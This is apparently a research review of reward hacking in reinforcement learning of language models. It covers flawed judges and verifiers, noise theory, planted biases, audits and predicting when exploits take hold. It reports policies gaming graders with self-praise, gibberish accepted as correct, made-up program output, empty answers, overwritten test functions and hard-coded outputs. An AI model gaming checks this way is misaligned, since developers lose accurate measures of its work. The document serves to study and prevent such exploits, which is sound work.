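The judges without rubrics are also language models, and human doctors might have minded the length less. But if these judges are roughly right, training against the strong judge showed no visible peak only because the measure of true reward was too narrow. By the broader measure, the model ended training worse than it started. The stronger judge still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 1 point with the strong judge, compared with 2.3 points with the weak one. But even a perfect judge could not fully make up for a rubric that omits what matters, because it would grade only what the rubric covers.

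### How long an exploit can stay hidden

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit any one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted biases of their own. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular format, a blessing, and the model's praise for its own answer. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, eight combinations in all.

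The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, learned to exploit six of the eight. The researchers dated the start of each exploit to the step when both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had passed set thresholds. To reduce the effect of any one choice of thresholds, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common step.

Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. On the instruction-following tasks, the policy exploited the favoured words by step 116, the format by step 301 and self-praise only by step 478, although the bonus was the same size each time. The policy was quicker to exploit features that tended to appear in good answers early in training, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. A developer who stopped the self-praise run at step 400 would have seen no hacking and might have concluded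 that the judge was sound. The researchers suggest that the two combinations the policy never exploited may also have needed more steps.

In five of the six runs, the exploit's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of catching on. By contrast, the curves of Gao and colleagues are smooth and average over many small errors by the proxy. When a judge has one large flaw, the true reward may show no sign of trouble until just before it starts to fall, so fitting a curve to the early part of the run won't reveal the peak.

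The researchers also trained the same policy without any bonus, which is the comparison needed to show that the grader caused the problem. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and the model trained without a bonus reached 47.4.

| Planted bias | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 44.4 |
| Blessings | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 |

Self-praise left the model worse than before training, while the other two biases erased part or most of the improvement. On the instruction-following tasks, all three exploited biases left the model below its starting score. These scores are from the end of training, so they don't show how high each run climbed before then. But on Arena-Hard, some of the hacked models lost little or nothing. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the judge in that test gives higher scores for the same features, which is a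 reason to be wary of using one language model to check for overoptimization against another.

### A more accurate verifier that was easier to fool

Developers usually choose a grader by measuring how often it is right on a fixed set of answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that this method can select the wrong grader. They trained a Qwen model on maths problems with a two-part grader. A program first compared each answer with the key, and a small language model then reviewed the answers the program had rejected, since some were correct but written in an unusual form.

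The small model was a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without further training, it raised the policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. The researchers then trained it specifically to verify answers. After that, on the difficult cases it had to review, 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%.

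The verifier was now better by both measures, but training against it produced a worse policy. After about 450 training iterations, the proxy reward rose sharply while the true reward, as estimated by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier marked as correct. Even the best saved version of the policy scored only 55.6.

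A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence of how well it will grade answers that nobody has written yet. It may grade every sensible answer correctly and still accept an answer that consists of a single brace character, and a policy that samples millions of answers has many chances to find such an error.

The untrained verifier could also be exploited. When Huang and colleagues tested it directly with prepared tricks, many worked, and the team suspected that their policy was too weak to discover them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) later repeated the comparison with policies that had first been taught to produce such tricks occasionally. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate verifier in all three runs and the untrained one in only one of three.

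A verifier can be both accurate and robust. Two other verifiers in the study by Huang and colleagues were equally precise on the difficult cases, with 90% of their acceptances correct. One wrote out its reasoning first, which gave the text of the answer a chance to steer the verdict, and it accepted 22% of wrong answers that opened with a misleading claim to be correct. The other, xVerify, gave its verdict directly and accepted 0.2% of them. When the researchers trained a policy against xVerify, the proxy reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate, and the policy's AIME score was still rising at the end of training.

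Larger judges are usually harder to fool, but not always. The prepared tricks worked 1.2% of the time on a general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 12% of the time on a maths-specialized version of the same size.

### What happens after a repair

Once developers find an exploit, they can change the judge to reject it. Meta's researchers did this with Gaia2, a set of tasks in which an agent uses the apps on a simulated phone. *ARE* (2025) first described the case, and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The verifier required exact matches for details such as email addresses and used a judge to assess the wording of messages. In search tasks, it checked only the agent's final message to the user, so the result depended almost entirely on the judge's assessment of that message.

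The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code. In the published example, the user asks whom they have the most events with. The agent says it has found the answer but gives a long string of unfinished template commands and no name, and the judge passes it. The researchers added a second, task-independent check on the style of the message, which stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking in their follow-up experiments.

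A narrower repair worked less well for Lyu and colleagues. In four runs, they added a rule that rejected one trick and trained the policy again, and each time it went on to exploit a different trick. They could usually predict which one from how often the policy already produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it. They had planted 14 kinds of trick in the policy beforehand, so an ordinary policy might have taken much longer to find the next one. The comparison still favours broad repairs, because Meta's style check covered any message that looked wrong, while a rule against one string leaves every other flaw in place.

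The effect of improving the judge therefore depends on the improvement. A larger reward model, or one trained on more data, delays the peak and raises it. Patching a single trick tends to lead to a different exploit. A judge that resists whole classes of tricks can prevent a peak for an entire run, as xVerify did, though some exploits develop so late that a longer run might still have peaked.

The peak therefore limits how much compute is useful when training against one unchanging grader. Developers can go past it by retraining or repairing the grader as the policy changes, provided they can use a better measure of quality to decide when to do so. That is much easier in maths, where the judge has a reference answer, than in medicine or writing, where the policy can satisfy every line of the rubric and still produce a worse answer.

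## Do grader errors slow training, cap it or reverse it?

Verifiers give simple verdicts but still make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that programs for checking maths answers accept almost no wrong answers but reject 7% to 14% of right ones on average, usually because of an unexpected format. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs. Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. In some experiments, a model learned almost as well when the verifier got one verdict in five wrong, but in others, a flaw that affected few outputs at first drove accuracy almost to zero.

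Much of the disagreement arises because studies examine different kinds of error. When errors are random, every right answer is equally likely to be marked wrong, and every wrong answer is equally likely to be marked right, whatever the question or wording. Systematic errors depend on something in the question or answer, such as a format or a keyword. A policy can learn to cause or avoid many systematic errors, but it can't learn to cause random ones.

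### The case for tolerance

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier by two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference is a statistic called Youden's index:

*J* = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1 and a coin toss has a *J* of 0. If a verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, *J* is negative.

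The average reward is TPR for a right answer and FPR for a wrong one, a gap of *J*. After GRPO's normalization, the average advantage of a right answer therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If *w* is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, Rad and colleagues show that in the simplest case it changes at the rate

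d*w*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *w*²(1 − *w*)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. The size of *J* affects only the speed, which is why Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. If they are right, extra compute can make up for any verifier that is better than chance.

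One study tested the effect of grader errors by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verifier's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
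| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. But the noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps, so, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge, the results can't show that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged.

The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ because of σ. When the model gets 12.8% of answers right and the verifier rejects 70% of those, about 4% of rollouts pass, so σ is about 0.19 and *J*/σ is about 1.6. When the verifier instead accepts 70% of wrong answers, about 74% of rollouts pass, so σ is about 0.44 and *J*/σ is about 0.7. False positives therefore weaken the signal more than false negatives do while a model still fails most of its tasks.

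Random errors can also cap accuracy if the developer uses a KL penalty. Training then settles where the increase in the penalty would cancel any further gain in reward. A noisier verifier leaves a smaller average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers, so training settles at a lower accuracy, and more training doesn't raise it.

### Flipping a whole group's rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report the most encouraging numbers. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with three unit tests per problem and 16 rollouts per group. Each time a problem came up, with probability *p*, they flipped every test result in the group, so that passes became failures and failures became passes.

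A short derivation shows why the model can still learn. Flipping turns each reward *r*ᵢ into 1 − *r*ᵢ and the group mean *m* into 1 − *m*. The distance from the mean becomes

(1 − *r*ᵢ) − (1 − *m*) = −(*r*ᵢ − *m*)

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage *A*ᵢ simply changes sign. Averaged over the random choice, the advantage is

(1 − *p*) *A*ᵢ + *p* (−*A*ᵢ) = (1 − 2*p*) *A*ᵢ

If the verifier flips 20% of its verdicts, the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. If it flips 50%, the average signal is zero. This agrees with the theory of Rad and colleagues, because a verifier that flips a share *p* of its verdicts has a TPR of 1 − *p* and an FPR of *p*, so *J* is 1 − 2*p*.

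| Groups flipped | Average signal left | Score late in training | Difference from clean run, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 | |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0% | 0.355 | −53.5 (runs varied too much for a useful interval) |

The score is the average share of unit tests passed, with a small deduction for answers that contain no code block. It fell by at most 1 point at every noise level tested up to 20% and by about 2 points at 30%, and the loss grew quickly after that. The intervals are wide enough that the loss at 20% noise could be almost 3 points, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems.

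The derivation is also only approximate for a real run, because GRPO clips large updates and does so asymmetrically for positive and negative advantages. The researchers also didn't flip the deduction for missing code blocks, so some useful signal remained even at 50%.

Flipping the verdicts for a whole group of rollouts is a mild form of noise because it keeps or reverses the group's entire ranking, whereas flipping individual verdicts mixes good and bad rollouts together. With 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues got a final score of 0.883 when they flipped whole groups, close to the clean run's 0.884. The score was 0.863 when they flipped single rollouts and 0.852 when they flipped single test results, though they ran each of these two settings only twice.

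They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass, and the results depended heavily on the judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best true reward was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.704 by step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but a larger share of what the smaller one accepted was wrong. Each judge was tested in only one run, but these runs are the most realistic in the study.

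Tolerance of grader errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions. A Qwen model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to 72%, close to the 76% it reached with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although *J* was still 0.4.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

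An earlier study by Shao and colleagues reported that a Qwen maths model trained entirely on wrong answer keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. After a fuller check using GPT-5 models, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data.

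When Zhu and Kang trained a model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answer keys, it finished about 9 points below the clean run on MATH-500 and 10 points below it on AIME problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. They stopped after three passes through the data because further training brought no improvement, so the wrong keys appear to have capped the model's performance rather than just slowed its training.

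The wrong keys were answers that the model had produced before training, which made them easy to reproduce. With these keys, the model earned 149% more reward on average than with correct ones. The error is systematic because, on each question, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer that the model already tends to give.

*J* is then negative on every question. The model should have collapsed according to Rad and colleagues' theory, but it ended slightly above its starting accuracy with one attempt per problem. It had probably still learned from the rewards to format its answers properly.

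*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a wrong label only if the policy can produce it. If no rollout in a group matches the label, the group provides no learning signal.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a similar method but found more tolerance for wrong answer keys. It replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of keys replaced, most models scored close to those trained on clean data. Qwen models withstood up to 70% on maths and science, but both Qwen and Llama models deteriorated at 50% on graph problems. Zhu and Kang found no safe level, measuring a loss of 1.5% with only 10% of keys wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that an error rate tolerated by one model on one subject will be safe for another model or subject.

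Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 (62%). They corrected these and trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models trained on the original tasks were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate. Because only the labels differed, this is strong evidence that better labels improve training, even for large models.

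### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, it may be possible to adjust the updates instead of fixing the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The first replaces the observed reward *r* with

(*r* − FPR) / *J*

Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so that *J* is 0.7. The adjusted reward is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for a pass and −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14, for a failure. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1. A wrong answer's average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages. Cai and colleagues omit GRPO's usual normalization because it would cancel the adjustment.

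When *J* is small, the division makes individual rewards very large and training unstable. The second method avoids this and needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 20%, the method gives each accepted answer a weight of +0.2 and each rejected answer a weight of −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and, if the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. The update therefore shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones. A small language model rechecks a sample of the rejected answers during training to estimate the false-negative rate.

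This second correction raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter maths model from 41.1 to 43.1 across six benchmarks. In a harsher test with a smaller model, Cai and colleagues made the grader much more likely to reject right answers in some formats than in others. *J* stayed between 0.35 and 0.75, but without a correction the model's score still fell from 20.3 to 17.6. With either correction, it reached 31 or 32.

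Zhu and Kang got much weaker results with the second method. They gave it the true error rate and trained with half of the answer keys wrong, but it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO, and it made one model significantly worse on the database tasks. The method assumes that errors occur at the same rate on every question, whereas a wrong key makes the verifier reject every right answer to that question.

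Real verifiers also make errors in clusters. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that errors were substantially correlated within groups of rollouts from Qwen2.5 models. A correction based on the verifier's overall error rate may therefore not suit individual GRPO groups. A majority vote among several verifiers doesn't solve this either, because the errors are correlated across rollouts of the same task. Some of the clustering may occur because some questions are harder than others.

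### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of random and systematic errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so the researchers always knew the true reward. They added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. Each main run lasted up to 500 steps, and each step used 64 new problems with four rollouts per problem.

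| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers written with a common bracket symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
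| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used the bracket symbol, both models stopped using it and then improved almost as much as with a perfect verifier. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. Learning took longer, but the answers that earned reward were still correct, so training still improved accuracy.

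Among the exceptions, OLMo finished training 13.5 points behind when half its right answers were rejected at random, so the delay lasted longer than the run. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the policy can't earn reward there. False negatives also lower scores in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting them in a maths verifier raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

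Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then passed, so more precise answers earned little extra reward, and accuracy levelled off well below the clean run's. The "Certainly" false positives also produced a plateau, while the "python" ones made both models almost useless.

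### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

When the trigger word was "Certainly", both models began with it and then worked through the sum mostly as before. When it was "python", they wrote a short program, which they could not run, and made up its output. Rewarding "python" therefore also reinforced a bad way of doing arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger *t*, it is

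*C*(*t*) = average of *A*\* over the rollouts that contain *t*

where *A*\* is the advantage that a rollout would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, so that right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong answers −1. If a word appears in three right rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5. If it appears in one right rollout and three wrong ones, it is −0.5. A positive value means that the behaviour associated with the word tends to go with right answers.

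To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time planting a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
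| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually spread and led to a plateau. The model kept doing sums correctly, but once nearly every answer contained the phrase, a correct sum earned no extra reward. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start. With "reason step by", the model learned to keep repeating its instructions without giving an answer. Negative-advantage phrases that were rarer at the start, such as "let me verify", tended to disappear because correct answers without them also earned reward.

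The trigger also has to work reliably to cause a full collapse. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, both models learned slowly but did not collapse fully. Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model learned to exploit the word, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

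### A lower error rate that did more harm

Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can produce a worse model. Their approximate verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. When they halved the range to cover only one side, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because errors on one side keep rewarding the model for guessing in the same wrong direction, while errors on both sides roughly cancel. Huang and colleagues had a similar result with their more accurate verifier.

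When grader errors caused a plateau, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step let the model keep improving almost as far as in a run without grader errors, though more slowly. With the "python" error, using the verifier on every tenth step only slowed the collapse, but using it on every second step prevented it.

In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed verifier then accepted every rollout, so the models learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. If nine steps in ten use the flawed verifier, the developer pays for up to ten times as many rollouts to get the same amount of useful training. Mixing the two verifiers is therefore worthwhile mainly when perfect checks cost much more than rollouts, as when they need a human expert.

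### How *J* changes during a run

The optimistic and pessimistic results fit together once *J* is allowed to change during training. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones:

*J* = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

If the errors are random, *J* stays at 0.7, and the run needs perhaps 1.4 times as many steps. But suppose the 20% are wrong answers that contain a particular phrase. As the policy learns to use the phrase, more of its wrong answers pass, until all of them do:

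*J* = 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1

The same verifier is now grading different answers. The only rollouts that fail are correct answers it wrongly rejects, so every negative update makes a correct answer less likely. More compute helps in the first case and hurts in the second, although the two verifiers looked equally good at the start.

A negative *J* is a clear warning, but a positive *J* doesn't guarantee that a run is safe. The "python" verifier accepted every right answer, so its *J* could never fall below zero, yet accuracy still collapsed. Rad and colleagues' equation assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to pass, but in the "python" runs a made-up program output always passed, while an honest attempt passed only if the arithmetic was right. The policy therefore moved towards made-up outputs and lost its right answers.

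Real verifiers can drift in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without an answer key and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both models, its *J* would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. They also describe ten otherwise identical maths runs graded by a judge that nobody had deliberately weakened. In five of them, the policy collapsed, mostly by learning to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

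Some real grader flaws are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that naturally let some wrong programs through. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. A gap between the proxy reward and the true reward is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has stopped learning.

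### From toy sums to large runs

The ETH Zurich results are unlikely to be flukes of one small model. Egashira and colleagues saw the same outcomes in three repeated runs and with the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, and broadly similar ones with two other training algorithms. But the effect of each flaw depended on the starting model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that trigger did not harm it. Approximate grading, which had caused only a plateau in the original models, made this Qwen model collapse at most settings.

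The sums were also unusually easy to exploit, because one word worked on every problem. A large developer trains on thousands of different environments, and a trick that works on one grader may fail on the next. That makes exploits less likely to dominate a whole run, though they could still stop progress on a particular kind of task. But graders for agentic coding tasks often have flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a program known to be wrong that still passed the tests.

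The experiments are also short by industry standards. Each Python run by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 GPU-hours, while the longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000, over 1,500 times as many. A model that seems only delayed after 500 steps might later catch up or level off, and runs this short would miss an exploit that takes tens of thousands of steps to spread. The experiments show that a flawed verifier can cap or reverse training, but not how often that happens in large runs.

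## Does more training make exploits more likely?

A flaw in a grader does no harm until the policy finds it, and a short run may end before that happens. In most experiments that track exploits step by step, cheating is rare at first and spreads as training continues. But the delay before it spreads ranges from under 100 steps to longer than the experiment lasted, and under some conditions exploits become less common relative to honest answers.

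### When exploits outgrow correct answers

Moya and colleagues worked out when exploits become more common under a verifier that never changes. They sort outputs into correct ones, exploits and rejected ones, and assume that the verifier accepts every correct output. Let *p* again be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are exploits. Training raises *p*, but *q* can rise or fall, because a correct output and an exploit earn the same reward.

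A rise in *q* lowers the true reward, *p*(1 − *q*), only if it outweighs the gain from a higher *p*. That happens when

*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*)

Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of outputs and 20% of those are exploits, so the true reward is 0.48. If further training raises the acceptance rate to 62% and the share of accepted outputs that are exploits to 22%, the true reward rises slightly, to 0.484. If that share reaches 23% instead, the true reward falls to 0.477.

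Whether *q* rises at all depends on how the three groups of outputs respond to changes in the policy's weights. For each group, let *s* be the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The exploits' share of accepted outputs grows if and only if

leakage + hack bias > 0

leakage = (*s*_exploit − *s*_correct) · (*s*_correct − *s*_rejected)

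hack bias = *q* × |*s*_exploit − *s*_correct|²

The dot in the leakage formula multiplies two directions, and the result is positive when they point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways.

Hack bias arises because exploits contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs. It is never negative, and it grows as exploits become more common, so exploits can make further exploits more likely.

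Leakage measures how much learning to do the task favours exploits over correct outputs as a side effect. It is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones favours exploits even more than correct outputs. For example, if the verifier rejects most programs because they print their results in the wrong format, the policy will learn the right format. That helps correct programs, but it may help hard-coded ones more, since the format was nearly all that made them fail. Leakage is negative when learning to solve the problem favours correct outputs over exploits, and negative leakage can outweigh hack bias.

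The simplest policy has one adjustable number for each group of outputs and nothing shared between them. Its leakage is −1 and its hack bias is 2*q*, so exploits gain ground only if they already make up more than half of the accepted outputs. In a language model, all outputs depend on the same weights, so the threshold can be much lower. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness kept improving when *q* started at 0.1, improved for a while and then declined when *q* started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when *q* started at 0.5.

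An early check would find no problem with a run like the one that started at 0.3. One reason the true reward in such runs can later fall is that *p* grows more slowly as it approaches 1. If the differences between the groups' directions stay fixed, the formulas make the growth of *p* proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)² and the growth of *q* proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). As acceptance rises from 60% to 90%, the growth of *p* therefore slows about sevenfold, while the growth of *q* slows less than threefold. A drift towards exploits that was previously outweighed by the gain in acceptance can then start to lower the true reward.

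### What audits add

A developer can't tell from a verifier's scores whether exploits exist. Moya and colleagues prove that even a developer who knows there are some can't use the scores to identify them. The training record would be the same whether a given accepted output was correct or an exploit, so a monitor that uses only the record must be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases.

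No automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct answers. If the labels "correct" and "exploit" were swapped, the record would stay the same, so the correction would act the same way and suppress correct answers instead. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, and neither does a penalty that limits how far the policy moves.

An audit establishes whether an accepted output is really correct. Training can then be corrected to make the exploits that audits find less likely, but this can also make correct outputs less likely, because the same weights produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove any part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted output is either correct or an exploit, so any probability the exploits lose must then go to correct outputs.

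The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every exploit the policy produces and the correction is stronger than the verifier's pressure towards exploits. It also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output. If it does, correct answers can become rarer along with exploits.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

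| Training method | Accepted by the verifier | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer audited | | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, even though the proof assumes every answer is audited. But there was only one exploit to learn, the audits were always right, and the model could often answer correctly without the exploit. A large run would also need many more audits than people could do. If half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts passed, auditing a quarter of those would take about 660,000 checks, so a developer would need a slower but more reliable automatic grader.

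### How a rare exploit takes hold

Exploits usually start out in far fewer than 30% of rollouts. Training can't reinforce an exploit that never appears in a rollout, so the first effect of a longer run is to give the policy more chances to find one. If an exploit appears once in 100,000 rollouts, a run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each has about a 54% chance of producing it at least once. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, it would appear about 53 times.

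Appearing once isn't enough, as the experiments by Lyu and colleagues on maths judges show. They predict which trick a policy will exploit first from what they call exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × share that use the trick × share of those the judge accepts

Exposure is the number of times per step that a trick initially earns a reward. With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1, while one that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the more common trick first, even though the other one is more likely to pass the judge when it appears.

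Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, while in only six was it the one the judge accepted most often. Tricks with twice the exposure took hold in roughly half the time. The first trick to take hold in each run had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the policy before these runs because it almost never used them on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained any of the 14 tricks. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the tricks would have earned less than 0.03 rewards per step, about 70 times below the lowest exposure at which a trick took hold. Three comparison runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

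Such a run might still learn to exploit the reward if it went on long enough. At 0.028 rewards per step, it would take about 8,400 steps to collect even 234 rewards from tricks, or perhaps a third as many steps if training made the tricks more common, as it did in the prepared runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with twice as many rollouts per step. This is a long extrapolation, and it could be wrong because a trick spreads only if it passes more often than the policy's other answers. As the policy gets better at maths, those other answers may pass so often that the trick disappears.

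Hard problems make this escape less likely. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair on hard problems, the other on easy problems, and everything else the same. The policy initially solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Exploitation took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. GRPO's formula helps explain this, as it does for Wong and colleagues' coding puzzles, because a successful exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as it would have on an easy one. Developers who move to harder tasks as a model improves may therefore keep recreating the conditions in which exploits spread.

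After a model starts exploiting the reward, further training can also make its exploits more successful. Once most responses in a group use one exploit, another can become more common only if the judge accepts it more often. In three runs, a second exploit of this kind took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit in advance in two runs, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

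### Predicting the step at which cheating takes over

If developers knew how long a run could last before exploits became widespread, they could plan around that point. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict this point, which they call onset, before training. They define it as the step at which at least half of the rollouts contain an exploit.

Their data come from 325 runs with small Qwen3 models, which produced over 19 million rollouts. The tasks were programming problems with one of two loopholes. In some runs, the model could replace the function that tested its code, the same exploit Wong and colleagues used to study monitors. In others, the prompt showed the example tests, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs.

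For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else, rather than reproducing the language model's weights. At each simulated step, it draws a set of outcomes, then adjusts the probabilities using effects learned from a few real runs. Exploits spread through the simulated run because a successful exploit on one problem can raise the probability of exploits on others.

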